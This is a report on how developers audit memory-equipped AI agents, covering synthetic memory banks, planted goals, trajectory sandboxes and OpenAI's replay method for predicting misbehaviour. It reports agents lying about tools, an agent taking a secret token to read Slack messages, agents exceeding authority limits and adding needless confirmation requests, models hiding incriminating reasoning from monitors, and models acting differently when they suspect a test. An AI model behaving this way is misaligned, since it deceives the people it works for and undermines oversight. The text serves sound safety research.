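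The researchers suggest that the change may occur because a larger memory draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or because routine talk of settings and services makes passwords seem ordinary to handle. The harmless material both enlarged the memory and added talk of settings, so either could explain its effect. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with longer instructions points to the content rather than the size, but they used different agents and tasks.

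These are the most recent models in any of the memory experiments, and developers have since replaced them. None of the experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026. Stronger models may resist better, as Opus did compared with Haiku. But GPT-5.4's results differed between two platforms because the software that manages the memory also matters, so a model's general ability is not enough reason to assume it will resist better.

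The experimenters also filled these memories themselves. A real agent may store less than they did, or fail to use what it stores. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a test of how agents acquire skills over a long series of tasks, OpenClaw ran its process for consolidating memories every hour, but the process never moved a memory into the permanent file that every later session reads. OpenClaw promotes a memory only after three signs that it has been useful and three different searches by the agent, and no memory in the test met that standard. This was partly because the researchers had left memory search unset, but a shorter trial with search switched on promoted nothing either. When the agent met a task it had solved before, its memory made no measurable difference to the result. If memories are not promoted, an agent's permanent memory has little opportunity to change its behaviour, but the agent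 also learns little on the job.

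## Can a synthetic memory bank stand in for months of work?

Most researchers who measured these changes chose what went into the agent's memory, because they could not wait months for it to fill. A developer auditing an agent before release has the same problem. Nobody has used the agent yet, so its memory bank is empty. The developer has to make a synthetic memory bank to see how the agent behaves with a full one.

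To build a synthetic memory bank, a developer can write the memories directly, feed a prepared series of tasks through the agent's own memory system, or let the agent work for a long time in a simulated workplace where its actions affect what happens next. Writing the memories directly gives the developer the most control over what the bank contains. A simulated workplace gives the least control but comes closest to how a real bank forms.

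### Writing the memories directly

The quickest method is to put text directly into the memory store. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this for the OpenClaw agents, using routine developer conversations. The entries can also come from other agents' work. *Harness the Memory* (2026), a comparison of memory designs, uses a ready-made bank of 100 successful task records from the public AgentGym collection and 100 real failures by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Every design received the same bank, so any difference in results had to come from how the design used it.

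With this control, an auditor can also change one entry and leave the rest alone, decide how many notes mention passwords, or give next year's model the same bank as this year's. But the agent did not write these notes, and a language model that invents six months of office notes will probably produce typical ones and leave out the odd local habits that an agent would learn in a real office. *DolphinBench* (2026), a memory test built on generated conversation histories for three invented workers, similarly lists as a limitation that its histories may lack the variety of styles, languages and habits found in real conversations.

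An auditor who writes memories directly also skips the agent's own decisions about what to store. OpenClaw promoted nothing to its permanent file in the skills test described earlier, so an auditor who filled that file by hand would be testing a state the agent might never reach. The audit could raise a false alarm, or miss a danger in notes that the agent would have written but the auditor did not think of.

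### Feeding in a scripted stream of tasks

An evaluator can instead write the events and let the agent's memory system decide what to store, merge and discard. For their medical practice, Al-Tawaha and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a stream of events about 13 patients whose conditions and treatments changed over time. Because the patients' stories overlapped, the memory system could confuse one patient with another. A bank made this way contains the agent's own summaries and mistakes, and the evaluator can still run the same stream through a second agent.

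The synthetic stream has to be long enough for memory failures to appear. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compares memory designs on short histories and on histories of up to nine weeks. A design that keeps a curated set of notes within a fixed budget did best on short histories, with 94.2 percent of answers correct. As the history grew, it discarded old notes, and its recall of early material fell from 96.3 to 72.2 percent. A layered design scored 93.2 percent at nine weeks. The paper tests recall rather than conduct, but an agent that has lost its early notes may also have lost an early instruction to ask before deleting anything, and an auditor who used a short stream would miss this.

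A scripted stream leaves out the consequences of the agent's actions. If the medical assistant promises a patient an appointment that does not exist, the patient never calls to complain, because the next message was written before the assistant made the promise. DolphinBench has a related limitation, since it loads the whole history before testing begins. Mixing the two, as *DolphinBench* suggests, would be closer to continuous use.

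### Letting the agent work in a simulated company

Several groups built simulated companies in 2026. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes one whose databases, networks and history exist before anyone sets a task. The agent's job and the simulated date determine what it can see and change. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a program that generates a whole organisation and then reconstructs one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files as they would stand on a chosen day. The agent can't see the correct answers and has to work out from the evidence what needs doing.

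These simulations supply a detailed past, but the agent had no part in it, like a new employee with access to the archives. To form memories through its own successes and failures, the agent would have to work in the simulation for months, and designers have found it hard to make a simulation both realistic and long. *MiniCorp* (2026) reviews this work and observes that most workplace tests shorten the period so much that running a company becomes a single task. TheAgentCompany uses real office software with scripted colleagues. EnterpriseArena covers 132 months, but inside an abstract financial model.

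Emergence World, which MiniCorp also reviews, is closer to what an auditor would need. It runs continuously for weeks, its agents have persistent memory, and their actions have irreversible consequences. When researchers changed only the underlying model, some societies governed themselves stably and others lost their population. That is fairly strong evidence that long simulations can reveal differences between models. But Emergence World simulates a society of people, and a developer cannot infer from that society's stability how an assistant will treat a customer's files. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls for tests in settings such as trading sandboxes and long-running web services, where experience has real consequences and evaluators can run a memoryless copy under identical conditions.

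This realism leaves the evaluator with less control. Two runs of the same simulation can diverge after the agent's first decision, so a difference between two models may be due to luck. The evaluator needs many long runs to find out.

### Planting a suspect memory

An auditor can also combine the methods by letting the agent build up an ordinary history, saving its state, and then changing one thing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,520 tests roughly this way in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* The agent first worked through a session and stored only facts it had observed or the user had supplied. The researchers then saved the state and made a hidden change to the simulated world, which in some tests left a remembered fact out of date. They watched what the agent did based on its memory, and could rerun each test from the saved state with everything else the same.

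In his essay for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen proposes changing the agent's memory instead. The auditor plants a note that expresses a bad goal, lets the agent continue with unrelated work, and checks whether the goal spreads. A developer could ask the new model to help write such memory banks, since on Mallen's assumptions the model is not yet badly misaligned. The auditor would have to look for more than exact copies of the note, because an agent may restate the idea in a summary or act on it without writing anything down. Running the agent with the same memory bank, minus the note, would show what it would have done anyway.

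The harmless material around the note also matters. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemoryDojo, a test that tracks both a planted item and anything the agent derives from it. In that test, adding harmless interactions changed how often the planted material reached later tasks. A note that disappears in a nearly empty test bank might therefore persist in a full one, or the reverse.

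Planted goals can reach later sessions. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a harmful goal that it could not yet carry out. The agent sometimes stored the goal, and a later agent with ordinary instructions acted on it, even after 100 sessions of unrelated work. Because the first agent's instructions contained the goal or the values behind it, the study did not measure how often an agent would come up with such a goal by itself. Planting goals in an audit has the same limitation, because it can show whether a bad idea would survive only if somebody has already thought of that idea.

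### Why a bank of the right size may still be wrong

Mallen doubts that any of these methods would reproduce the most worrying cases, even if the synthetic bank were as large as a real one. A real bank builds up over many rounds. In each round the agent chooses what to keep, and that choice influences what it does and keeps in the next. A developer cannot produce the result of this selection without running the rounds, and a deployment contains far more of them than any audit could.

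An example with invented numbers shows what repeated selection can do. Two copies of an agent process expense claims, each at a different large firm. Each copy handles 200 claims a month that have a missing receipt. It can ask the employee for the receipt, which takes days, or take a shortcut by estimating the amount and filing the claim at once. At first, both copies take the shortcut 10 percent of the time. Managers praise 60 percent of the shortcut claims and 30 percent of those where the agent asks for the receipt.

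At the end of every month, each copy replaces its old notes with 50 new ones about claims it has just handled. Copy A picks the claims at random, while Copy B picks only claims that earned praise. The following month, each copy takes the shortcut as often as the shortcut appears in its notes.

Let s be the share of claims on which copy B takes the shortcut in a given month. Among the claims that earn praise, the share of shortcuts is

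0.6s / (0.6s + 0.3(1 − s)) = 2s / (1 + s).

This doubles the odds of a shortcut, s/(1 − s), every month. Copy A's share stays at about 10 percent on average.

| End of month | Shortcuts in A's notes (%) | Shortcuts in B's notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 31 |
| 3 | 10 | 47 |
| 4 | 10 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 78 |
| 6 | 10 | 88 |

After six months, both banks hold 50 accurate notes about missing receipts, but about five of A's notes describe an estimated amount, compared with 44 of B's. An auditor who asked a language model for 50 notes about missing receipts would match both banks in size and topic and could easily miss this difference. Imitating B's preference for praise once, by selecting praised claims from the original agent's work, brings the share of notes that describe an estimated amount to only 18 percent. Reaching B's 88 percent takes six rounds, each starting from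 the agent as changed by the previous round.

The example assumes that the agent copies its notes faithfully. Some models do follow rewarded precedents in tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored them in the 40 hand-written cases described earlier, and an agent that ignored them here would stay at 10 percent. The example also shows a limit of Mallen's argument. Anyone who knew what B's bank contained could write a good imitation in an afternoon, but the months of selection are hard to replace because the auditor would learn from them what to write.

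### Does the order of events matter?

If a memory bank affects an agent's behaviour only through its contents, an auditor could collect plausible contents in any order and avoid much of the work. The shuffling experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues gives this idea some support, because leaks between contexts still mostly rose with the size of the memory after they scrambled the stream.

*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports on an agent in a simulated household that worked through the same 600 tasks in four shuffled orders, turning its experience into reusable skills after every 30 tasks. Across the shuffled orders, the agent completed between 57.5 and 63.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 63.2 percent in the original order. The spread is modest, but these totals could hide larger differences in how the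 agent behaved on particular tasks.

The order of records matters much more when a memory system has to discard some of them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, built memories twice from the same records, once in the original order and once in reverse. One of their systems grouped similar records and kept only the latest to arrive in each group. In one case, a user had described the joy of making a budget with friends and later discussed unrelated financial activities. The system kept the budgeting conversation in one order but discarded it in the other, losing the only record that could answer a question about it.

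The researchers then checked whether such losses affected the model's answers. On 33 questions where reordering had removed the one useful record, the model answered 21 percent correctly. Restoring that record raised accuracy to 88 percent, while adding a different record of equal length raised it only to 28 percent. Xu and colleagues designed this system to expose the problem, and they tested factual recall. But real memory systems also merge and discard records, and a lost record could also be a warning or a refusal.

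Sometimes even a different history has little effect. *PATH-Bench* (2026) gives agents the same probes after mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable experience. On tool-use tasks, every agent stayed within about five percentage points of its starting level, and three did as well or better after the unfavourable history. On programming tasks, however, performance declined along the way, and the two histories had visibly different effects.

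None of this settles Mallen's case, because the shuffled streams did not react to the agent. Shuffling copy B's claims within one month would hardly alter its notes, since the same claims would earn praise. B differs because its notes in March affect how it handles claims in April. A goal that leads an agent to write reminders to its successors depends on the same kind of feedback.

### Trajectory sandboxes

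Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a test environment, called a trajectory elicitation sandbox, that includes this feedback. A trajectory is the path an agent's behaviour takes as it learns. The evaluator runs many copies of a learning agent in parallel through a long series of sessions. At regular intervals, the evaluator switches off learning, tests each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then lets it continue. After many runs, the evaluator has a rough picture of how the agent can change and how often it ends up in an undesirable state.

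The evaluator can supply the inputs to test particular conditions and attacks systematically. Simulated users can also supply them, reacting to what the agent has done. An agent that chooses its own next task can generate its own inputs, although it might choose differently if it recognises the sandbox as a test. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people, or the agent's reflection on its own work. For the expense claims, the evaluator would need simulated managers who sometimes praise a fast answer, and enough months for that praise to affect the agent's behaviour.

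The paper also proposes training a predictive monitor on the recorded trajectories. Each training example would pair an agent's state and upcoming interactions with the behaviour that the evaluator later measured. After release, the monitor could warn that a customer's agent was likely to start behaving badly, in time to intervene. This is still mostly a proposal. As an example, the paper cites a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a single session.

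The sandbox depends heavily on its simulated people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service-style tasks. The real people gave varied judgements across eight aspects of quality, while the simulated users were uniformly more positive. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more faithfully.

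This kind of error would undermine the expense test. Suppose simulated managers praise 95 percent of the claims filed immediately and 90 percent of the slow ones. The odds of a shortcut then rise by only about 6 percent a month, and after six months copy B's notes contain 13 percent shortcuts instead of 88 percent. The auditor would conclude that the agent was stable, even though the sandbox had the right task, the right duration and a working feedback loop.

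*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users in coding and writing. Together, the simulated users missed some common kinds of behaviour and displayed others that real users did not. Combining two simulators with different strengths is a first attempt to narrow the gap. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) sets out a way to compare simulated office workers with recordings of a real office, but each simulation has five workers and lasts eight hours. Small errors that hardly matter over a day could add up over six months.

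### Sensitivity and attractors

Even with perfect simulated users, a sandbox might not predict what happens in deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two possible obstacles from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose next state depends on their present one.

One is the sensitivity to small differences that makes a limit on the size of updates unreliable. If two states of a chaotic system begin a distance d₀ apart, the distance after time t is roughly

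d(t) = d₀ · e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast they separate. A forecast is useful until this distance reaches some tolerable limit D, which happens after a time (1/λ) · ln(D/d₀). Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps only a little. If the difference between two agents doubles every week, measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends the forecast by just over three weeks.

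This is a serious problem for synthetic banks, which can only approximate real ones. If learning agents are chaotic, testing with a bank that closely resembles a customer's in January may reveal little about how that customer's agent will behave in June. Randomness in the model's outputs does not remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaotic behaviour plausible in learning agents but do not claim to have found it.

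The other obstacle is that an agent may have several attractors. An attractor is a region that a system settles into, and the starting points that lead there form its basin. A learning agent might settle into careful habits in most offices and careless ones in a few, so observing it in one office could fail to reveal how it would behave in another. Stored memories can reinforce themselves, because the agent retrieves them, acts on them and stores the result. Users can strengthen this effect by rewarding what the agent already tends to do.

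In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced something like this in a very small system. They gave a model a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of which contained the same false figure. At each of 150 steps, the model saw eight records picked at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. Nobody deleted anything, told the model the truth or warned it about errors.

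The researchers ran five fairly small models three times each. The share of false records fell to 31 percent or less in eight of the 15 runs, rose above 93 percent in six, and ended just over half in one. Three of the models had both low and high results, even though the starting records were the same. In a larger set of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 recovered, and eight finished in between. The state of the store after two steps predicted 12 of the first 15 outcomes, and its state at step 30 predicted them no better. The researchers could not explain why the outcome was settled so early.

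Stronger models also had this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store. But the result depends on how the memory works. Replacing random retrieval with a search for similar records cut the rate of bad outcomes by 50 percentage points in stores that began mostly true, but hardly changed it in those that began mostly false. The researchers also note that the upper extreme is a ceiling, not strictly an attractor, because the store never loses its one true record. The experiment involves single facts, not goals or conduct, so it does not show that deployed agents behave this way. The average false share across all runs was close to the actual result in only about 8 percent of them, so an auditor who averaged over many synthetic banks could be misled.

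Both obstacles make it easier to demonstrate danger than to rule it out. One pair of runs in which almost identical agents diverge sharply proves that the system can be sensitive, and one run in which an agent settles into deceiving its users proves that this outcome is possible. To rule out either, an evaluator would need to know something about every state the agent could reach. Every sandbox run of a safe agent would end well, but so could every run of an agent that settles into dangerous behaviour only in rare cases.

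Many good runs still provide some evidence. By a standard statistical rule, if 300 independent runs produce no bad outcome, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Among 50,000 customers, a rate just under 1 percent could still mean nearly 500 bad agents. The calculation also assumes that the sandbox resembles deployment, which is the point in dispute, and that nobody is trying to cause harm. An attacker can search for inputs that lead the agent into a bad basin, and the agent may stay there after the attack ends.

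### Can developers design the obstacles away?

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how common or severe both obstacles are in a given agent, and that developers may be able to choose forms of learning that avoid them. They recommend investigating this empirically by testing today's memory-equipped agents in sandboxes.

Researchers need a testable definition of an attractor. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) proposes one with four conditions for language models that repeatedly process their own output. First, an observer must be able to predict from the measured state, with at least 70 percent accuracy, which region a run will end in. Second, the system must return to that region or stay there more than chance would explain. Third, the finding must hold under different ways of representing text as numbers. Fourth, the region must draw runs back or trap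 them. A region that meets three of the four counts as "attractor-like". The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they let laboratories check each other's claims.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents with contractive updates, which bring two different states closer together when both receive the same experience. If every update shrinks the difference to 90 percent of its previous size, about half a percent of it remains after 50 updates. The effects of errors in a synthetic bank would then fade over time, but so would the effects of anything the agent had learned early on. A customer who pays for an agent that remembers might not want that.

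The other suggestions also involve trade-offs. An agent that seeks out novelty will visit more of the states an evaluator wants to see, but will probably be more sensitive to small differences. One that avoids surprises will be steadier but may settle into habits that are hard to change. A developer can also stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or pause and roll back its learning when a monitor can no longer track where it is heading. These last two measures can be used even while the obstacles remain, because they limit how far the agent can change while nobody can predict its behaviour, much like the bounded updates described earlier.

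A sceptic can answer that no general-purpose learning agent will avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible and argue that only experiments will settle it. They also acknowledge that adopting such designs would be voluntary, and that commercial pressure will not persuade every developer to do so.

### The missing comparison with real banks

The most direct way to judge a synthetic memory bank would be to compare it with a real one. A researcher would take the bank an agent had built up over months of real use, make a synthetic bank of the same size and subject, attach each to a copy of the agent, and run the same probes on both. No published study appears to have done this.

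The method for measuring the difference already exists. *Memory Contagion* (2026) compares an agent that retrieves from a biased memory store with the same agent retrieving from a clean one. It defines the effect of the bias as

Γ = D(A with biased store, A with clean store),

where A is the agent and D is the distance between its two patterns of behaviour. An evaluator scores the agent's actions in both conditions, and D is the smallest average amount by which the scores would have to move to turn one set into the other. With a real and a synthetic bank in place of the biased and clean ones, a small Γ would mean that the synthetic bank was a good substitute, at least for those probes. A researcher would still have to repeat the comparison at several stages, since two banks that produce similar behaviour today could lead the agent in different directions afterwards.

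Suitable real memory banks also exist. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent that built one up over several research campaigns in computational chemistry. Its developers reran four tasks from the project with and without the bank. On one task, setting up a simulation of how molecules bind, a DeepSeek model without the bank passed one of ten checks in one run and four in another. All four runs with the bank, two of them by another model, passed all ten. High scores were expected because the answer key came from the bank itself. Auditors will find it more useful that errors in the bank also carried over into later work, and that correcting the bank repaired the agent's behaviour without any change to the model. A researcher could ask someone who knew only the bank's size and subject to write an imitation, then count how many of those errors the imitation missed.

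## Can replaying real conversations supply the missing realism?

A developer who builds a synthetic memory bank has to guess what users will ask and how they will react. But if an earlier model is in use, the developer has a record of real requests and can test the next model on them. OpenAI published a method for this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. It makes the situations in an audit far more realistic, but it improves the realism of the agent's memories much less, because the record shows what an older model did and the new model contributes only the next reply.

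### How Deployment Simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) randomly pick user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and call this part the prefix. They delete the rest, including the current model's reply, and the candidate (the model awaiting release) writes a new one.

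An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed yet. The evaluators add any it finds to their list of categories and write fixed instructions for a grader, a language model that checks whether a reply belongs in a category. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast for that category is 20 in 100,000. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the candidate's real conversations, and the evaluators compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

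Suppose a user has spent ten messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asks it to check a train time. The evaluators keep the ten messages and the question but have GPT-5.4 write the answer. If GPT-5.4 claims to have looked up the timetable when it hasn't, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of misconduct when candidate X answers prefixes from the traffic of its predecessor Y, and r(X) is the rate when X is in real use. The method uses r(X → Y) as an estimate of r(X).

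The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series and 20 categories of misconduct. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test because the team fixed them before anyone had looked at the outcomes. However, the team improved the method after GPT-5.4 was already in use, so these forecasts were not strictly made before release.

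### How good the forecasts were

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the headline result that replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misconduct would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for standard tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both figures match the paper, but they are based on only 13 cases, of which replay got 12 right and the standard tests got seven. Each case is one category of disallowed content in one of three releases, and the researchers counted only those where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

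Three of the six misses by the standard tests concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompt, so the tests gave no direction. Without those three cases, replay gets the direction right in nine of the remaining ten, and the standard tests in seven. When Williams and colleagues include small changes, replay is right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16. Replay is probably the better guide to direction, but its advantage is smaller than the headline result suggests.

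Its rate estimates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 17.5 or 5.7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, gives a median factor of 1.5. The median is lower because a few very large errors pull up the average.

Instead of replaying conversations, a developer could assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. This takes almost no work, and for GPT-5.4 it predicted about as well as replay. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was not significantly lower on the measure the researchers chose in advance (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

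| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, though, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that do. The stronger reason to prefer replay is that it can identify a change before release, which a forecast of no change never can. Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as its predecessor.

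The worst miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after the release, which lets them split the total error into two factors:

r(X) / r(X → Y) = [r(X) / r(X → X)] · [r(X → X) / r(X → Y)].

The first factor comes from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and the second from using the predecessor's conversations. The environment differences caused most of the large errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since changed that software.

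The method can also discover misconduct. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit after the release. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages, a figure that appears in the announcement but not in the paper.

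### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying a chat reply takes little more than the conversation before it. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent may call hundreds of tools, and the results depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original task. Developers also can't safely give an unreleased agent access to the live systems, since it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

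Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tool results. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same call. The simulator could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original task, and it had a database of past tool calls and results and read-only access to network services. The record of the original task becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's.

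They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and had to pick out the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5 percent when it had all of it, about the 50 percent expected from guessing.

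OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The simulated endings fooled the judge 42.6 percent of the time, somewhat less often than in the earlier study.

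Serious flags fell by half, which is good evidence that Astra behaves better on this kind of work. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop may come from the model disclosing less in its reasoning.

### Evaluation awareness and how it biases an audit

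Replay is also attractive because the conversations look real. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, because it expects someone to check. It may also behave worse. OpenAI points out that a model can be careless because it wrongly believes nothing in its environment is real.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, b₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and b₀ its rate in the others. The audit measures

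a·b₁ + (1 − a)·b₀.

If the agent almost never suspects a test at work, its real misbehaviour rate is close to b₀, and the audit underestimates it by about a·(b₀ − b₁). For example, a hypothetical agent might recognise half its tests and misbehave in 1 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would then misbehave in 3 percent of audit tests but about 5 percent of cases at work. The formula assumes that recognised tests are otherwise like unrecognised ones. In practice, the recognised tests may be the most extreme scenarios, and then an evaluator can't correct the estimate by discarding them.

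There is good evidence that suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3, an older OpenAI model, sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test. This reasoning changed how often it misbehaved. During one stretch of training to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it reasoned this way rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although that training included no alignment tests.

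Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The table gives the percentage of transcripts that met each description.

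| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.4 | 5.1 | 98.9–100 |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0–26.8 |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.8–76 |

Each range covers several groups of traditional tests, some measuring ability and others behaviour. The separate copy seems to have recognised the tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

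The contrast is striking, but it applies mainly to synthetic tests. OpenAI says many of its traditional tests also use real traffic and do not have this weakness. The Decoder's claim that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested" goes beyond the measurements, which cover only what a second copy of the model could detect and what the first copy wrote down.

The results for newer agents are less reassuring. In the Codex replay, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra might be more prone to suspect a test than the mix of models that produced that traffic, or it might have noticed flaws in the simulated tools. Separating these explanations would require applying the same measure to Astra's real work after release. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed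 signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain Astra's better result, although unstated awareness still could.

Apollo Research found much higher rates when it tested Astra in invented scenarios. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the highest. Given so much awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

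### Could the memory give the test away?

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent can recognise an audit by its memory, so what follows is inference. If exam-style wording can reveal a test, an implausible memory bank probably can too. If an auditor tells a capable agent with an empty memory bank that it has managed a company's accounts for a year, the agent could notice the contradiction. But an empty bank would look natural if the scenario were set on the agent's first day at work, because every customer's agent starts with one.

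An artificial bank could fail in other ways. A language model that writes a year of notes in one sitting may give them all the same style, leave out dull or abandoned work, or refer to files that don't exist on the machine. An agent that has written real notes before might also notice that the artificial ones don't read like its own. The more an agent uses its memory, the more chances it has to find such faults.

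The nearest evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI gave Astra a simulated clock and told it that it had anything from four minutes to a year to finish a task. Astra ignored 15.0 percent of warnings when given a year and 17.2 percent when given four minutes. But it also spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting, and OpenAI cautions that the lower figure may reflect reduced effort. The test suggests that an artificial sign of long duration can change behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, though it does not show that Astra realised the clock was simulated.

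A developer could fairly easily check whether a synthetic memory bank raises suspicion. It could run the same tasks with a real memory bank, a synthetic one and an empty one, then apply the three measures from the GPT-5.2 study to each. If the synthetic bank did raise suspicion, the developer might do better to leave it out of some tests, even though those tests would not cover the effects of accumulated memory.

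### What replay leaves out for an agent that learns

Replay should work quite well for the first day after an upgrade. When a firm switches its assistant to a new model, the new model starts with the old one's notes and half-finished work. A developer could reproduce this by saving the memory bank as it stood at each past task and attaching it to the replay. OpenAI already restores the code from the time of the original task, along with stray files in the same folder, so this would presumably restore any notes an agent kept there.

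Replay diverges from real deployment after the first task, because every replayed task starts from what the predecessor wrote and how users reacted to the predecessor. If the candidate tends to record shortcuts that earned praise, it never reads those records during the replay. Replay therefore reduces the error from unrealistic scenarios but does not measure drift.

Williams and colleagues have some evidence that using the predecessor's history does little harm. It caused an error of at most about 2.5 for GPT-5.4, and in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But both findings come from chat, where a reply depends mostly on the current conversation, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work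 after a sudden change in what models can do, and lasting memory may well be such a change.

A more basic difficulty is that a new kind of memory has no past traffic to replay. OpenAI met something like this in September 2026, when it launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, have their own cloud computers, and follow up on work by email and Slack. No customer had used a dot before, so OpenAI had to invent most of the tests. In one, the agent worked through a chain of office tasks in which the limits of its authority kept shifting. The monitor flagged it for overstepping in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent with ten. None of the violations was severe. Ordinary replay has a model add one turn to a history that another model produced, so it would be poorly suited to finding an effect that grows with the agent's own work.

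Employees can supply some early traffic. OpenAI replayed 5,000 requests from its employees' dots, though it did so to check how often a separate safety reviewer would block ordinary work, not to predict how the agents would behave. A developer could let staff use a new memory system for several months and replay the resulting traffic before a public release. But an AI company's staff are unusual users, and OpenAI describes its Codex replays as mainly evidence about internal use for much the same reason.

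### Who can obtain the conversations

The developer holds the best data for replay but can't use all of them. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed names and other identifying details. They excluded temporary chats and data from ChatGPT Enterprise customers and from companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. These exclusions protect customers, but they also remove much of the work in which an agent would build up a long memory.

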